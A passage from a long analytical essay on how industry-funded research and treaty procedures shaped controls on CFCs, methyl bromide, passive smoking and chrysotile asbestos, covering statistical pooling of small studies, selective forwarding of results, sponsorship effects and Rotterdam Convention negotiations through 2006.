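At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the biggest users together could have blocked a change. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. If 90 developing and 60 other countries voted, an adjustment would need 100 votes, including at least 46 from the first group and 31 from the second. Either group can still block a change if most of its members object, but, unlike under the Rotterdam Convention, a single government cannot.

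The parties used the procedure almost immediately. At London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and at Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had ten more years. The original treaty had required only a 50% cut by 1998.

Adding a new substance is harder because it requires a formal amendment, which binds only the governments that accept it, although the Protocol's trade bans put pressure on the rest. The adjustment procedure therefore does not protect against doubt about whether to list a substance. But it makes a first listing with weak controls less valuable to a producer, because governments revisit the controls every few years with newer evidence and the existing ones stay in force meanwhile. Governments can also start with modest controls before settling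 how strict the final ones should be.

### Industry engineers on the panels

Parson argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) that much of the evidence for tightening controls on CFCs came from people who worked for industry. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy committee put the limit at 50%. Both relied on information from industry, and supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove them wrong.

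The technology panel that began work in late 1988 recruited engineers mainly from companies that used CFCs and divided them into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. The organisers at first excluded CFC producers because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction, though Gareau writes that the bar applied only to the overseeing panel. The engineers repeatedly found that users could cut CFC use further and faster than expected, and most of these judgments proved accurate or slightly cautious. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

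Parson attributes the engineers' candour partly to the Protocol, which had already committed governments to a 50% cut, so the engineers' employers needed alternatives and gained from pooling what they knew. He also credits the organisers, who chose members whose interests conflicted. It was risky for a company selling one alternative to exaggerate in front of competitors selling others and customers who would have to pay for the change. He found that when companies believed they could block further controls, they sent weaker people and the reports were poor.

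Industry employees still hold senior positions on the protocol's technical committees. UNEP's *TEAP Members*, which contains declarations signed around the start of 2025, lists as co-chairs a manager at the Japanese fluorinated-gas maker AGC and an engineer at Collins Aerospace, which makes fire-suppression systems. Their employers pay for their participation, but UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* requires members to serve as individuals and to disclose their interests every year. Members can therefore find out who pays a colleague and discount what they hear, whereas the tobacco companies' consultant at the 1993 pesticide meeting could influence colleagues who did not know who was paying him.

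### Producers with nothing else to sell

Gareau objects that this model worked for CFCs because the largest producers could make money from the change. He compares CFCs with methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that growers used mainly to sterilise soil for strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the Protocol in 1992. Its producers sat on the technical committee that assessed alternatives but had no plans to sell any. Committee members accused one another of bad faith. In 1995 most of them thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001, but some thought users could eliminate all of it and others only a few per cent.

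The presence of producers alone cannot explain the deadlock, because CFC makers joined the panels' work after 1990 without causing similar trouble. According to Parson, whom Gareau quotes, the leaders of the process faced the obstruction over methyl bromide that they had expected from CFC producers in 1989. One of the committee's co-chairs pointed out that the methyl bromide industry made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them.

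Doubt caused only part of the delay. The parties agreed in 1997 to end most uses of methyl bromide in industrialised countries by 2005, but they allowed exemptions wherever its loss would cause "significant market disruption". For CFCs, an exempted use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The United States threatened to leave the Protocol if the parties refused its requests for exemptions. It obtained exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, even though the committee had reported workable alternatives for strawberries and tomatoes.

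Controls can succeed before producers have a replacement. Industrialised countries stopped making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market, because users could avoid needless discharges and draw on large existing stocks. But a replacement can change what a producer is willing to believe, or at least to say in public, as it later did for some makers of the fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS. It can also give the producer a new product to defend. DuPont's main substitutes for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. By 1990 DuPont had stopped disputing the harm from CFCs, but when environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs that year, a DuPont spokesman urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that competitors' technologies could soon do the same job.

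## How paid studies can mislead a review without being false

Tobacco companies and CFC producers funded academic scientists, and many of the resulting studies were honest. A review committee usually judges studies one at a time, checking whether the methods are sound and the conclusion follows. A sponsor's studies can all pass that check and still mislead the committee, because the sponsor can influence which questions scientists study, how large the studies are, which results the committee sees and who summarises them.

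### Choosing the question and the method

A sponsor can pay for sound research on causes of harm other than its own product. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the US National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound, and it let cigarette companies point to asbestos as another cause of the disease. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) calls such research "distracting" and notes that peer review cannot catch it, since it may contain no technical error.

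The choice of method can also largely determine the result. Bisphenol A is a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone estrogen. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) reports that 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen. A report that these rats stayed healthy could be accurate and still provide little evidence about the chemical's effects on people.

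The choice of when to stop recording can also mislead. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs maize modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. After eight days, nearly all were dead. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybugs.

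R.J. Reynolds's 16 Cities Study compared exposure to secondhand smoke at home and at work. It grouped workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, argue that a proper analysis supports smoke-free workplaces, which would halve total exposure for people who live with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

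### Twenty small studies

Suppose that a chemical causes harm, and that 20 teams each run a small study with 30% power, meaning a 30% chance of detecting the harm with a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. On average, 6 of the studies will be significant and 14 will not. The manufacturer sends a review committee only the 14, all accurately reported. If the committee just counts how many studies found a significant effect, it will find none out of 14, and the chemical will appear harmless.

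Reading "not significant" as "no effect" is a mistake. A z-score measures how far a study's estimate lies from zero, in units of its random error. If the chemical is harmless, the score should be near 0, and a result counts as significant beyond about 1.96. If the chemical is harmful, a study with 30% power to detect the harm has an expected score of about 1.44, because random error will push a score centred there past 1.96 about 30% of the time. Most such studies therefore point towards harm, but not strongly enough to be significant on their own.

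A committee can detect a weak effect by pooling studies. When it combines 20 studies of equal size, the average effect stays the same, but the random error shrinks by a factor of √20, or about 4.47. The expected score therefore rises from 1.44 to 6.4. If the chemical were harmless, a score that high would occur less than once in a billion times.

Pooling only the manufacturer's 14 studies also shows the harm. Without the significant results, the average score falls from 1.44 to about 0.94, and multiplying by the square root of 14 gives a pooled score of 3.5. Chance alone would produce a score that large about once in 2,000 times. The selection makes the harm look about a third smaller, but anyone who looks at the estimates can still see it.

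A committee that counts verdicts would be misled even if it saw all 20 studies, because 14 found no significant harm and only six did. But if the chemical were harmless, only about one study in 20 should find a significant effect, and six or more would do so in only about one in 3,000 sets of 20 studies. Running more studies of the same size would not help such a committee, because 200 of them would split roughly 140 to 60. A single study with as many participants as the original 20 combined would almost certainly detect the harm.

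The calculation assumes that the studies are independent, measure the same thing and share no bias. If all 20 had used the unresponsive rats, pooling them would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Selection can also exaggerate a harm. If a campaign group circulated only the six significant studies, the effect would look about 80% larger than it is.

*Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) discusses a study of second-hand smoke with only 47 married, non-smoking lung cancer patients. The study put their relative risk at about 1.1, with confidence limits of 0.5 and 2.4, so the data fitted both a halving of the risk and more than a doubling. In Britain in 1986, *The Times* ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and said that the study involved over 12,000 people. Within days an industry-funded body, the Tobacco Advisory Council, was using the story. Yet the researchers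 who ran the study had pooled all the published studies and calculated an increase in risk of about 30%, as Peto and Doll pointed out in a later letter. The companies treated the IARC study in much the same way twelve years later.

### When policymakers see only real results

A committee that pools results correctly can still go wrong if the sponsor chooses more carefully which ones to pass on. In the example, an average of only one or two of the 20 studies would wrongly suggest that the chemical does no harm. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model of a propagandist who passes on only such results.

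Scientists in the model compare two actions. They know that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In a treaty review, A could stand for leaving a chemical alone and B for controlling it. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and then all the scientists update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.

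They update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides the odds by the same number. Someone who starts out 25% confident that B is better moves up to 33% after six successes in ten trials, or down to 18% after four.

Policymakers run no trials. They start out doubting B, listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs as the scientists do. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards only those that favour A to all the policymakers. Nobody falsifies or withholds any results. Even so, in many runs the scientists became more than 99% sure of B while the policymakers became nearly certain of A.

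If each study has ten trials, about 26% of the studies of B will have more failures than successes. When 20 scientists are all testing B, the propagandist has about five such results to forward in each round. Under the updating rule, a policymaker must then listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists before their full results outweigh the forwarded ones on average. This is partly because a policymaker may count the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. If policymakers count each result only once, listening to nine scientists is enough. Study size matters even more. With 100 trials in each study, two scientists are enough even when policymakers double-count, because large studies of B seldom have more failures than successes.

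In the simulations, policymakers erred most when they consulted few scientists, when the true difference between the actions was small, and when the studies were small. Adding scientists to the field often misled policymakers more if they still listened to the same number, because a bigger field produces more misleading results for the propagandist to forward. Where the propagandist was already succeeding in misleading policymakers, a long scientific debate misled them further, which is a reason to worry about treaty reviews that last for years.

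A propagandist with a research budget can run trials of B and publish only the results that count against it. The propagandist does best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. A thousand studies of one trial each would yield about 450 results against B, whereas one study of a thousand trials would almost certainly favour B. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that forwarding other people's results is often more effective, because it costs little and nobody can dismiss those results as industry science.

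They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. If most of the evidence supports one side, a review committee chair who gives both sides equal time may slow the committee in the same way.

The policymakers in the model never suspect that anyone has filtered the evidence they see. Real committee members may be warier, at least when they know who the sponsor is. The model shows that the strategy can work, but Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical documents to judge whether it delayed action on smoking.

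### Funding the like-minded and commissioning reviews

Money can also bias a field without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017) explain how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Scientists use different methods for their own reasons, and a company can fund the scientists whose methods tend to favour its product. Those scientists then publish more, run larger studies and train more students, and their methods spread.

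One of their examples is a class of heart drugs. Some researchers found that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, while others counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded only the first kind of study, and no researcher had to be dishonest for this to mislead doctors. Gaston Vettorazzi may likewise have formed his opinion before CORESTA hired him, but the payments helped put it in front of the pesticide panel.

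Gilmore and colleagues favour taxing industry to pay for independently managed research. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with other restrictions. The likely reason is that funders who reward past success will choose researchers whom industry has already made productive.

Selection by funders can be strongest after scientists have settled a question. Public funders then see little point in paying for more studies, so most new ones come from companies with a reason to contest the answer. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) says that this happened with asbestos, including chrysotile, and that a later reviewer who counts papers may report a new "consensus" that sponsors have bought.

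Sponsors also commission reviews. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, facing lawsuits from mechanics exposed to asbestos, sponsored review articles on the subject. LaDou and colleagues report that the three companies paid consultants almost $37 million between 2001 and 2008 to present these articles at scientific meetings and testify about them. After the EPA's 1992 report on second-hand smoke, a Swiss subsidiary of Philip Morris looked for "independent" consultants to write on the subject. The first article, by Peter Lee and a colleague, reviewed smoking and sudden infant death. Lee had also co-written the 1986 study of 47 patients. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of the article with the published version and with Philip Morris executives' comments on the first draft. The journal's readers saw only the published version.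 In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, a review of Lee's 1992 book on passive smoking, Law (1993) complained that the book did not disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry.

### How large the sponsorship effect is

The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero reported one of the largest such effects on record in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

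Authors with such ties wrote 31 of the 106 reviews, and 29 of those 31 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that industry affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for affiliated authors as for others (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

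These figures cannot show whether the companies changed their authors' minds or chose authors who already agreed. A committee that relied on the reviews would have had the same problem either way, and often could not have noticed it, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding sources, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

Researchers have studied drug trials far more than studies of chemicals. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results closely matched those of earlier reviews. One of these, a Cochrane review of 48 studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product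 worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

Differences by funding source can be much smaller among trials than among the passive smoking reviews. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of that gap may arise without bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. A trial's protocol also limits what its authors can conclude, whereas someone writing a conventional review can choose which studies to discuss.

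Standard quality checks may not reveal the effect of sponsorship. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examines reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, though four is a very small sample. The sponsored reviews scored no worse than the others on a formal assessment of bias, and most reviews in both groups scored badly.

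Sorting studies by funder works only if authors declare their funding. The most recent review to do this, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026), covers 500 studies of meat and health. Authors declared some tie to the meat industry in 78 of them, and the reviewers could not tell whether there was a tie in another 99. Authors declared meat industry funding in 63 studies, but also declared a conflict of interest in only 33 of those.

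### Tests for harmful dissent, and the case against them

Some philosophers have tried to define when dissent from an accepted scientific claim does more harm than good. Biddle and Leuschner start with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 for research contradicting the United Nations climate panel's 2007 report. They do not think the motive alone makes the offer wrong, because scientists often hope for a particular result, ambition and money can lead to good work, and outsiders can rarely establish what someone's motives are.

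They propose instead that dissent is harmful to science if it meets all four of these conditions: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences outside science; the dissenting research breaks an established standard of its field; it protects producers from the risk of a mistake by exposing the public to more risk; and the producers and the public are largely different people. The industry studies of bisphenol A illustrate all four. They used rats that do not respond to this type of substance, which broke a rule that researchers should choose animals that do. Experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had set out that rule.

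Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this approach. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) they call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. Miller describes their later objections to the four conditions. The conditions about producers miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits. The condition about standards can count legitimate dissent as harmful, because scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. For instance, one group may discard as noise what another considers a signal. If the majority decides such disputes, it can dismiss a critic who is right. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014) they also reject two older tests, whether dissenters respond to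 criticism and whether they share standards with their opponents.

Suspicion of industry ties can lead people to dismiss researchers unfairly, even where industry has behaved badly. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money and removed him from a policy discussion list after he questioned claims about second-hand smoke that he considered exaggerated. The case of James Enstrom is harder to judge. The American Cancer Society called his 2003 paper on passive smoking a "Tobacco Industry Study". He replies in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* that it was a university study based on the society's own data and that the industry had no part in conducting or writing it. Neither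 claim shows whether his analysis was correct.

Nash replies in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* that leaving harmful dissent alone is also dangerous, so targeting it is sometimes the best option. Miller tries to repair the conditions for judging dissent inappropriate. He considers it inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses a standard of evidence outside the workable range, such as one that rules out certain results in advance. He adds that accepted standards can also be unfair, because using the usual 5% significance level means treating a substance as safe until someone proves otherwise.

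In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott doubts that such conditions can settle hard cases. He points out that some researchers think dissent about bisphenol A deserves a hearing, although Biddle and Leuschner treat the industry studies as a plain example of bias. He also warns of "manufactured consensus", in which people claim that scientists agree when reasonable opposing views exist.

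De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is strong against any rule that would exclude a dissenter from a review. It is much weaker against using the same warning signs to decide what to check, because a committee doesn't silence anyone by asking for missing results. Le Bihan and Amadi (2017) similarly argue in *On epistemically detrimental dissent* that the core problem is skewed science that reaches the public effectively, whatever the motives and stakes behind it.

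### Signs a committee can check

Each of the following signs gives a committee something specific to request, but none proves bad faith. Academics with small budgets also run small studies and leave disappointing results unpublished. The committee should become more suspicious, though, if a sponsor shows several of the signs and refuses the requests.

- A submission counts the studies that were "not significant" but omits their estimates and confidence intervals. The committee can ask for the figures and pool them.
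- The studies were too small to detect an effect of the size in dispute. The committee can calculate their power from the number of subjects.
- The sponsor began more studies than it reported. Medical researchers can compare publications with trial registers. A chemicals committee would have to ask the company for a list of everything it commissioned.
- The method could hardly have shown harm, because the animals were unresponsive, the observation period was short or the researchers measured something only loosely related to the harm. The committee can ask whether the same method detects a substance already known to be harmful.
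- Results differ sharply between industry-funded and other studies. The committee can sort them by funder, bearing in mind that authors often fail to declare ties.
- A review does not explain how its authors chose the studies, who paid them or who commented on the drafts.
- An objector asks for more evidence but will not say in advance what evidence would be enough. DuPont's 1975 promise to act on "reputable evidence" had this fault. An honest sceptic may find the question difficult, but has little reason to refuse to answer it.

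## Chrysotile asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention, 1998 to 2025

The Rotterdam Convention's member governments agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing, but a few of them have blocked its listing ever since, because the Conference of the Parties decides by consensus. Under that rule, a review committee could recognize every misleading study and still fail to get a substance controlled. Asbestos producers had paid for decades of research that made chrysotile look less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos. The history of the meetings gives some evidence of how much that research mattered once a single objection could prevent listing.

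Asbestos is the commercial name for several minerals that form strong, heat-resistant fibres. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has very thin fibres that look like rolled-up sheets. The other kinds, the amphiboles, have solid, rod-like fibres and include brown asbestos (amosite) and blue asbestos (crocidolite). Chrysotile accounts for about 95% of the asbestos traded over the past century and all of it sold today. Most of it goes into cement for cheap roofing and water pipes.

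### What is settled and what is disputed

Chrysotile causes cancer. In 2009 IARC, WHO's cancer agency, convened 27 experts. They reported growing evidence linking every form of asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a rare and rapidly fatal cancer of the lining of the chest. They also found new evidence linking it to cancers of the larynx and ovary, according to a 2010 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. Nobody has found a level of exposure below which the risk of mesothelioma disappears.

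Scientists still disagree about how much less likely chrysotile is than the amphiboles to cause mesothelioma. The best independent evidence of a large difference comes from John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton of Britain's workplace safety regulator, who in 2000 compared cancer deaths among groups of workers exposed to different kinds of asbestos. By their estimates, and by those of the American researchers Berman and Crump, the amphiboles brown and blue asbestos are roughly 100 to 1,000 times as potent as chrysotile at causing mesothelioma. Studies of lung tissue also seem to support a large difference. In one British study, 98% of the asbestos fibres in people's lungs were amphiboles, although chrysotile had made up as much as 90% of the asbestos used in the country.

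Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, reject both kinds of evidence. Chrysotile fibres leave the lung fairly quickly, so a count made decades later cannot show how much someone breathed in, or whether it started a tumour before it cleared. The British researchers also did not examine the lining of the lung, where many fibres end up. This is a strong objection to the tissue studies, but it does not apply to Hodgson and Darnton's comparison, which relies on workers' past exposure. Baur and Frank argue that those exposure records are poor, and they cite researchers who attributed most of the apparent difference to them. In some animal experiments, chrysotile caused at least as many cancers as blue asbestos. LaDou and colleagues report that the EPA tried to calculate separate potencies for different fibres and then abandoned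 the work.

White asbestos seems likely to be less dangerous than other types, but how much less is uncertain. Arthur Frank, a physician who has testified for plaintiffs in hundreds of asbestos lawsuits, accepts that whether it is less dangerous is a legitimate scientific question, but he denies that a lower risk would make it safe.

If people's exposure matched the market, 95% chrysotile and 5% amphiboles, and amphiboles were 100 times as potent in causing mesothelioma, chrysotile would contribute 95 units of risk and amphiboles 500. By this rough calculation, chrysotile would cause about one in six of the mesotheliomas due to asbestos, or about one in fifty if amphiboles were 1,000 times as potent. But asbestos causes lung cancer more often than mesothelioma, and Peter Infante, a former US workplace safety official, holds that chrysotile is as potent as amphiboles in causing lung cancer.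 If he is right, chrysotile would cause about 95% of the lung cancers due to asbestos. A government could therefore accept the largest estimate of the difference for mesothelioma and still want to know what was in a shipment. The Rotterdam criteria do not require a chemical to be worse than a related one.

### The case for controlled use

Some defenders of chrysotile do not deny that it is dangerous. "We never said that chrysotile was not dangerous," Clément Godbout, president of the Chrysotile Institute, told the Center's reporters. The Canadian and Quebec governments and the asbestos industry funded the institute, which was based in Montreal. Renner (2007) reported in *Policy* that Godbout blamed the high rates of disease on amphiboles and on old practices such as blowing asbestos onto walls as insulation. He argued that, with good dust control, factories can use chrysotile to make affordable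 water pipes for poor countries.

Quebec's natural resources ministry added that nobody had proved the substitutes safer. The head of Mexico's asbestos trade association said that its members, along with Canadian and American producers, agreed in the 1990s to stop selling to factories without adequate safety measures, and that some plants closed as a result. If so, the industry sometimes acted on its own argument.

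The argument is weak because it depends on how people handle the material. LaDou and colleagues cite 15 reports by Quebec's public health institute, all of which found that Quebec itself had failed to achieve controlled use. They also cite a US government estimate that, of every 1,000 people who work for a lifetime at the legal American exposure limit, five will die of lung cancer and two of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Godbout conceded that some smaller Indian factories might not follow the rules, and said his institute had no power to police them. Factory rules also do not protect a builder who saws an asbestos-cement sheet. Barry Castleman, an adviser to WHO who also testifies for plaintiffs, said substitute roofing and pipes do not give off carcinogenic dust, and calculated that they cost at most 10% to 15% more to produce.

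A Rotterdam listing would give importing countries safety information and let them decide for themselves, so even someone who believes in controlled use has little reason to oppose it. Exporters had a commercial reason. Sheila Logan, a United Nations official who worked on the chrysotile negotiations, said they feared that some countries would treat the list as a blacklist and refuse everything on it. That fear may have been justified, but it has no bearing on whether chrysotile meets the criteria for listing.

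### Who paid for the research

In November 1965 the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association discussed doing its own research instead of leaving it to universities or the government. According to its minutes, which lawyers for asbestos victims later obtained, members cited the tobacco industry as an example because it had launched its own research programme and "now knows where it stands".

The association did pay for university research. J. Corbett McDonald, an epidemiologist at McGill University in Montreal, says the Canadian government approached him in 1964 about studying Quebec's asbestos miners and millers, and that he then asked the association for money. He later wrote about three dozen papers on chrysotile. McDonald attributed the miners' mesotheliomas to tremolite, an amphibole that contaminates the ore. He insists the industry never influenced his work, and recalls worrying that it took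 so little interest in the results.

David Egilman, a physician who testifies for plaintiffs, and colleagues later examined the association's published and unpublished studies and, according to Baur and Frank, found manipulated data and unsound sampling. The tremolite hypothesis can be judged separately from that charge. If it were right, workers exposed to nearly pure chrysotile should not develop mesothelioma, but studies of textile workers suggest that they do. McDonald may have sincerely believed the hypothesis, but it was still useful to the association because it attributed the disease to something other than the product.

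David Bernstein, an American toxicologist in Geneva, became chrysotile's most active scientific defender. He began studying it in the late 1990s at the request of a Brazilian mine operator, and the industry has paid for all his asbestos research. Union Carbide alone paid $400,623 for work in 2003 and 2005. By 2010 Bernstein had given talks in 19 countries at the industry's expense. He says no sponsor influenced his results and that he would work for any group that asked him.

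In one study, Bernstein exposed rats to chrysotile for six hours a day over five days and found no ill effects, while rats exposed to brown asbestos fared worse. The method could therefore detect a fibre already known to be harmful, but it was still likely to favour a fibre that clears quickly. An expert panel convened by a US health agency concluded that rodents clear short asbestos fibres about ten times as fast as people do. Many workers also inhale asbestos for months or years rather than five days.

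Georgia-Pacific, which was facing lawsuits over a wallboard joint compound that contained chrysotile, paid for the rat study as part of a series of such papers. Baur and Frank recount that a New York court found the company's lawyer had been closely involved in reviewing manuscripts before publication. None of the papers disclosed this, and two falsely stated that the company took no part in designing the study, analysing the data or preparing the manuscript. The court's findings show that readers could not rely on the disclosures, though they do not prove that the measurements were wrong.

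India's national study was more closely tied to the treaty. At the 2006 COP, the Indian delegate said that nobody had done experiments on "pure chrysotile" and that India was undertaking several studies. That April, an Indian ministry had told the National Institute of Occupational Health in a letter that the results of one of them were to include "generation of data which would justify the safe standards of its usage", along with reasons for keeping chrysotile off the Rotterdam list "or otherwise". *A government under an asbestos roof* (Krishna, 2008) quotes the letter and the minutes of the ministry's review committee, some of which were obtained through a freedom of information request.

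An association of asbestos-cement manufacturers paid 1.6 million rupees towards the study, just over a quarter of the money, and the government paid about 4.4 million. Industry representatives held half the seats on the review committee. Its minutes for December 2006 record that "The report will be finalised after due discussions with the asbestos industry." In April 2007 the committee asked a chemical industry representative and the institute to reword one part with "international sensitivities" in mind. Krishna campaigns for an asbestos ban, but the quoted documents matter more than his opinion of them. Although the words "or otherwise" left room for an unwelcome answer, officials who cite a gap in the science while ordering data to justify a product come close to manufacturing doubt.

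Canada's government withheld evidence. Before the 2008 COP, its health department, Health Canada, asked an international panel to assess how strongly chrysotile causes cancer. According to Bice Fubini, a chemist on the panel, the members agreed that chrysotile causes lung cancer, though it is less potent than the amphiboles in causing mesothelioma. Fubini also said that Bernstein, another member, had never disclosed his payments from Union Carbide. Health Canada would not release the members' conflict-of-interest forms.

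Health Canada received the report in March 2008 and still had not published it in September, a month before the COP. The panel's chair, Trevor Ogden, criticised "disguising economic and political decisions as scientific ones" and suspected that Canada did not want the report to interfere with its position on the treaty. The panel's conclusions would not have surprised WHO, but they would have made it harder for Canada to cite scientific disagreement, because the panel had agreed on lung cancer even though its members included a well-known defender of chrysotile.

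Reporters from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, who carried out the Center's investigation, traced nearly $100 million in public and private money that industry groups in Canada, India and Brazil had spent since the mid-1980s to keep asbestos on the market. Government sources in India put manufacturers' contributions there at about $50 million. Canada's federal and Quebec governments gave the Chrysotile Institute C$35 million. The groups lobbied, advertised and gave advice on handling asbestos, so the total covers their whole campaign to sell it and does not show how much they spent on creating doubt.

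### The Uralasbest study

Uralasbest runs a very large chrysotile mine in Russia's Ural Mountains. Evgeny Kovalevskiy, a scientist at a state institute of occupational health in Moscow, had studied its workers and cited the results as evidence that people can use chrysotile safely. He made this argument to Brazil's Supreme Court in 2012 as a witness for the Brazilian asbestos industry's institute. IARC then chose him and his institute as partners in a new study of the mine's workers. Russia's health ministry financed the study.

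A critic of the project set out the objections in *UN Scientific Agency collaborating with scientists involved in sabotaging UN Rotterdam Convention* (2013). Kovalevskiy's earlier study had not recorded cases of cancer. Its workers had first been exposed to chrysotile an average of only 25 years before, too recently to judge diseases that can take several decades to appear. Kovalevskiy had opposed listing at the 2011 meeting and was in the Russian delegation that opposed it at the 2013 COP. In November 2012 his institute and the health ministry organised a conference in Kiev that passed a resolution against listing, which the Russian delegation cited at the COP. Critics said the figures in a paper IARC presented at the conference were out of date and understated the harm. They also objected that the company and the ministry would apparently collect the new study's data.

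IARC and its Russian partners published the main results of their study in 2024, with Kovalevskiy as a co-author. The study covered more than 30,000 people who had worked at the mine and its mills between 1975 and 2010, and followed them to the end of 2015. Lung cancer deaths rose with dust exposure among men, but the pattern was less clear among women. Workers with the heaviest exposure to fibres had a higher risk of mesothelioma, although only 13 people in the study had died of it.

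These results contradict Kovalevskiy's earlier claims and would be hard to dismiss as the work of anti-asbestos campaigners. The critics' concern about the records still matters, mainly because missed cases of mesothelioma would make the risk look smaller than it was. There were too few mesothelioma deaths to settle the dispute over potency. The results also do not show that the conflict of interest was harmless. A scientist was helping to run a study of chrysotile while arguing in an official delegation that the treaty should not list it. In 2013, his delegation could benefit from IARC's reputation years before the study had results.

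### From the first recommendation to the 2006 agreement

Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 and ran its procedure on an interim basis until the convention came into force in 2004. In 2002 the interim review committee recommended adding chrysotile and four other forms of asbestos to the procedure. Governments added the other four in 2003 but postponed a decision on chrysotile, and in 2004 they again failed to agree on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006). Only chrysotile still had a substantial market, which suggests a commercial motive but cannot prove one, because the evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma was also stronger for the other four forms, all amphiboles.

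In early 2006, the permanent committee recommended listing chrysotile. IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, reported that the committee approved by consensus the text of the guidance document for importing countries.

At the COP that October, the president, Yue Ruisheng of China, asked delegates to deal first with the narrow question of whether the committee's work met the treaty's legal and procedural requirements. Canada spoke first and did not answer the question, saying instead that the COP was a policy body and that it did not support the listing. Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia backed Canada and called for "solid scientific evidence" of the risks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006). Some of them wanted to wait for the full text of a WHO report, of which delegates had only a summary. Ukraine and Iran said that the substitutes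 might be more dangerous.

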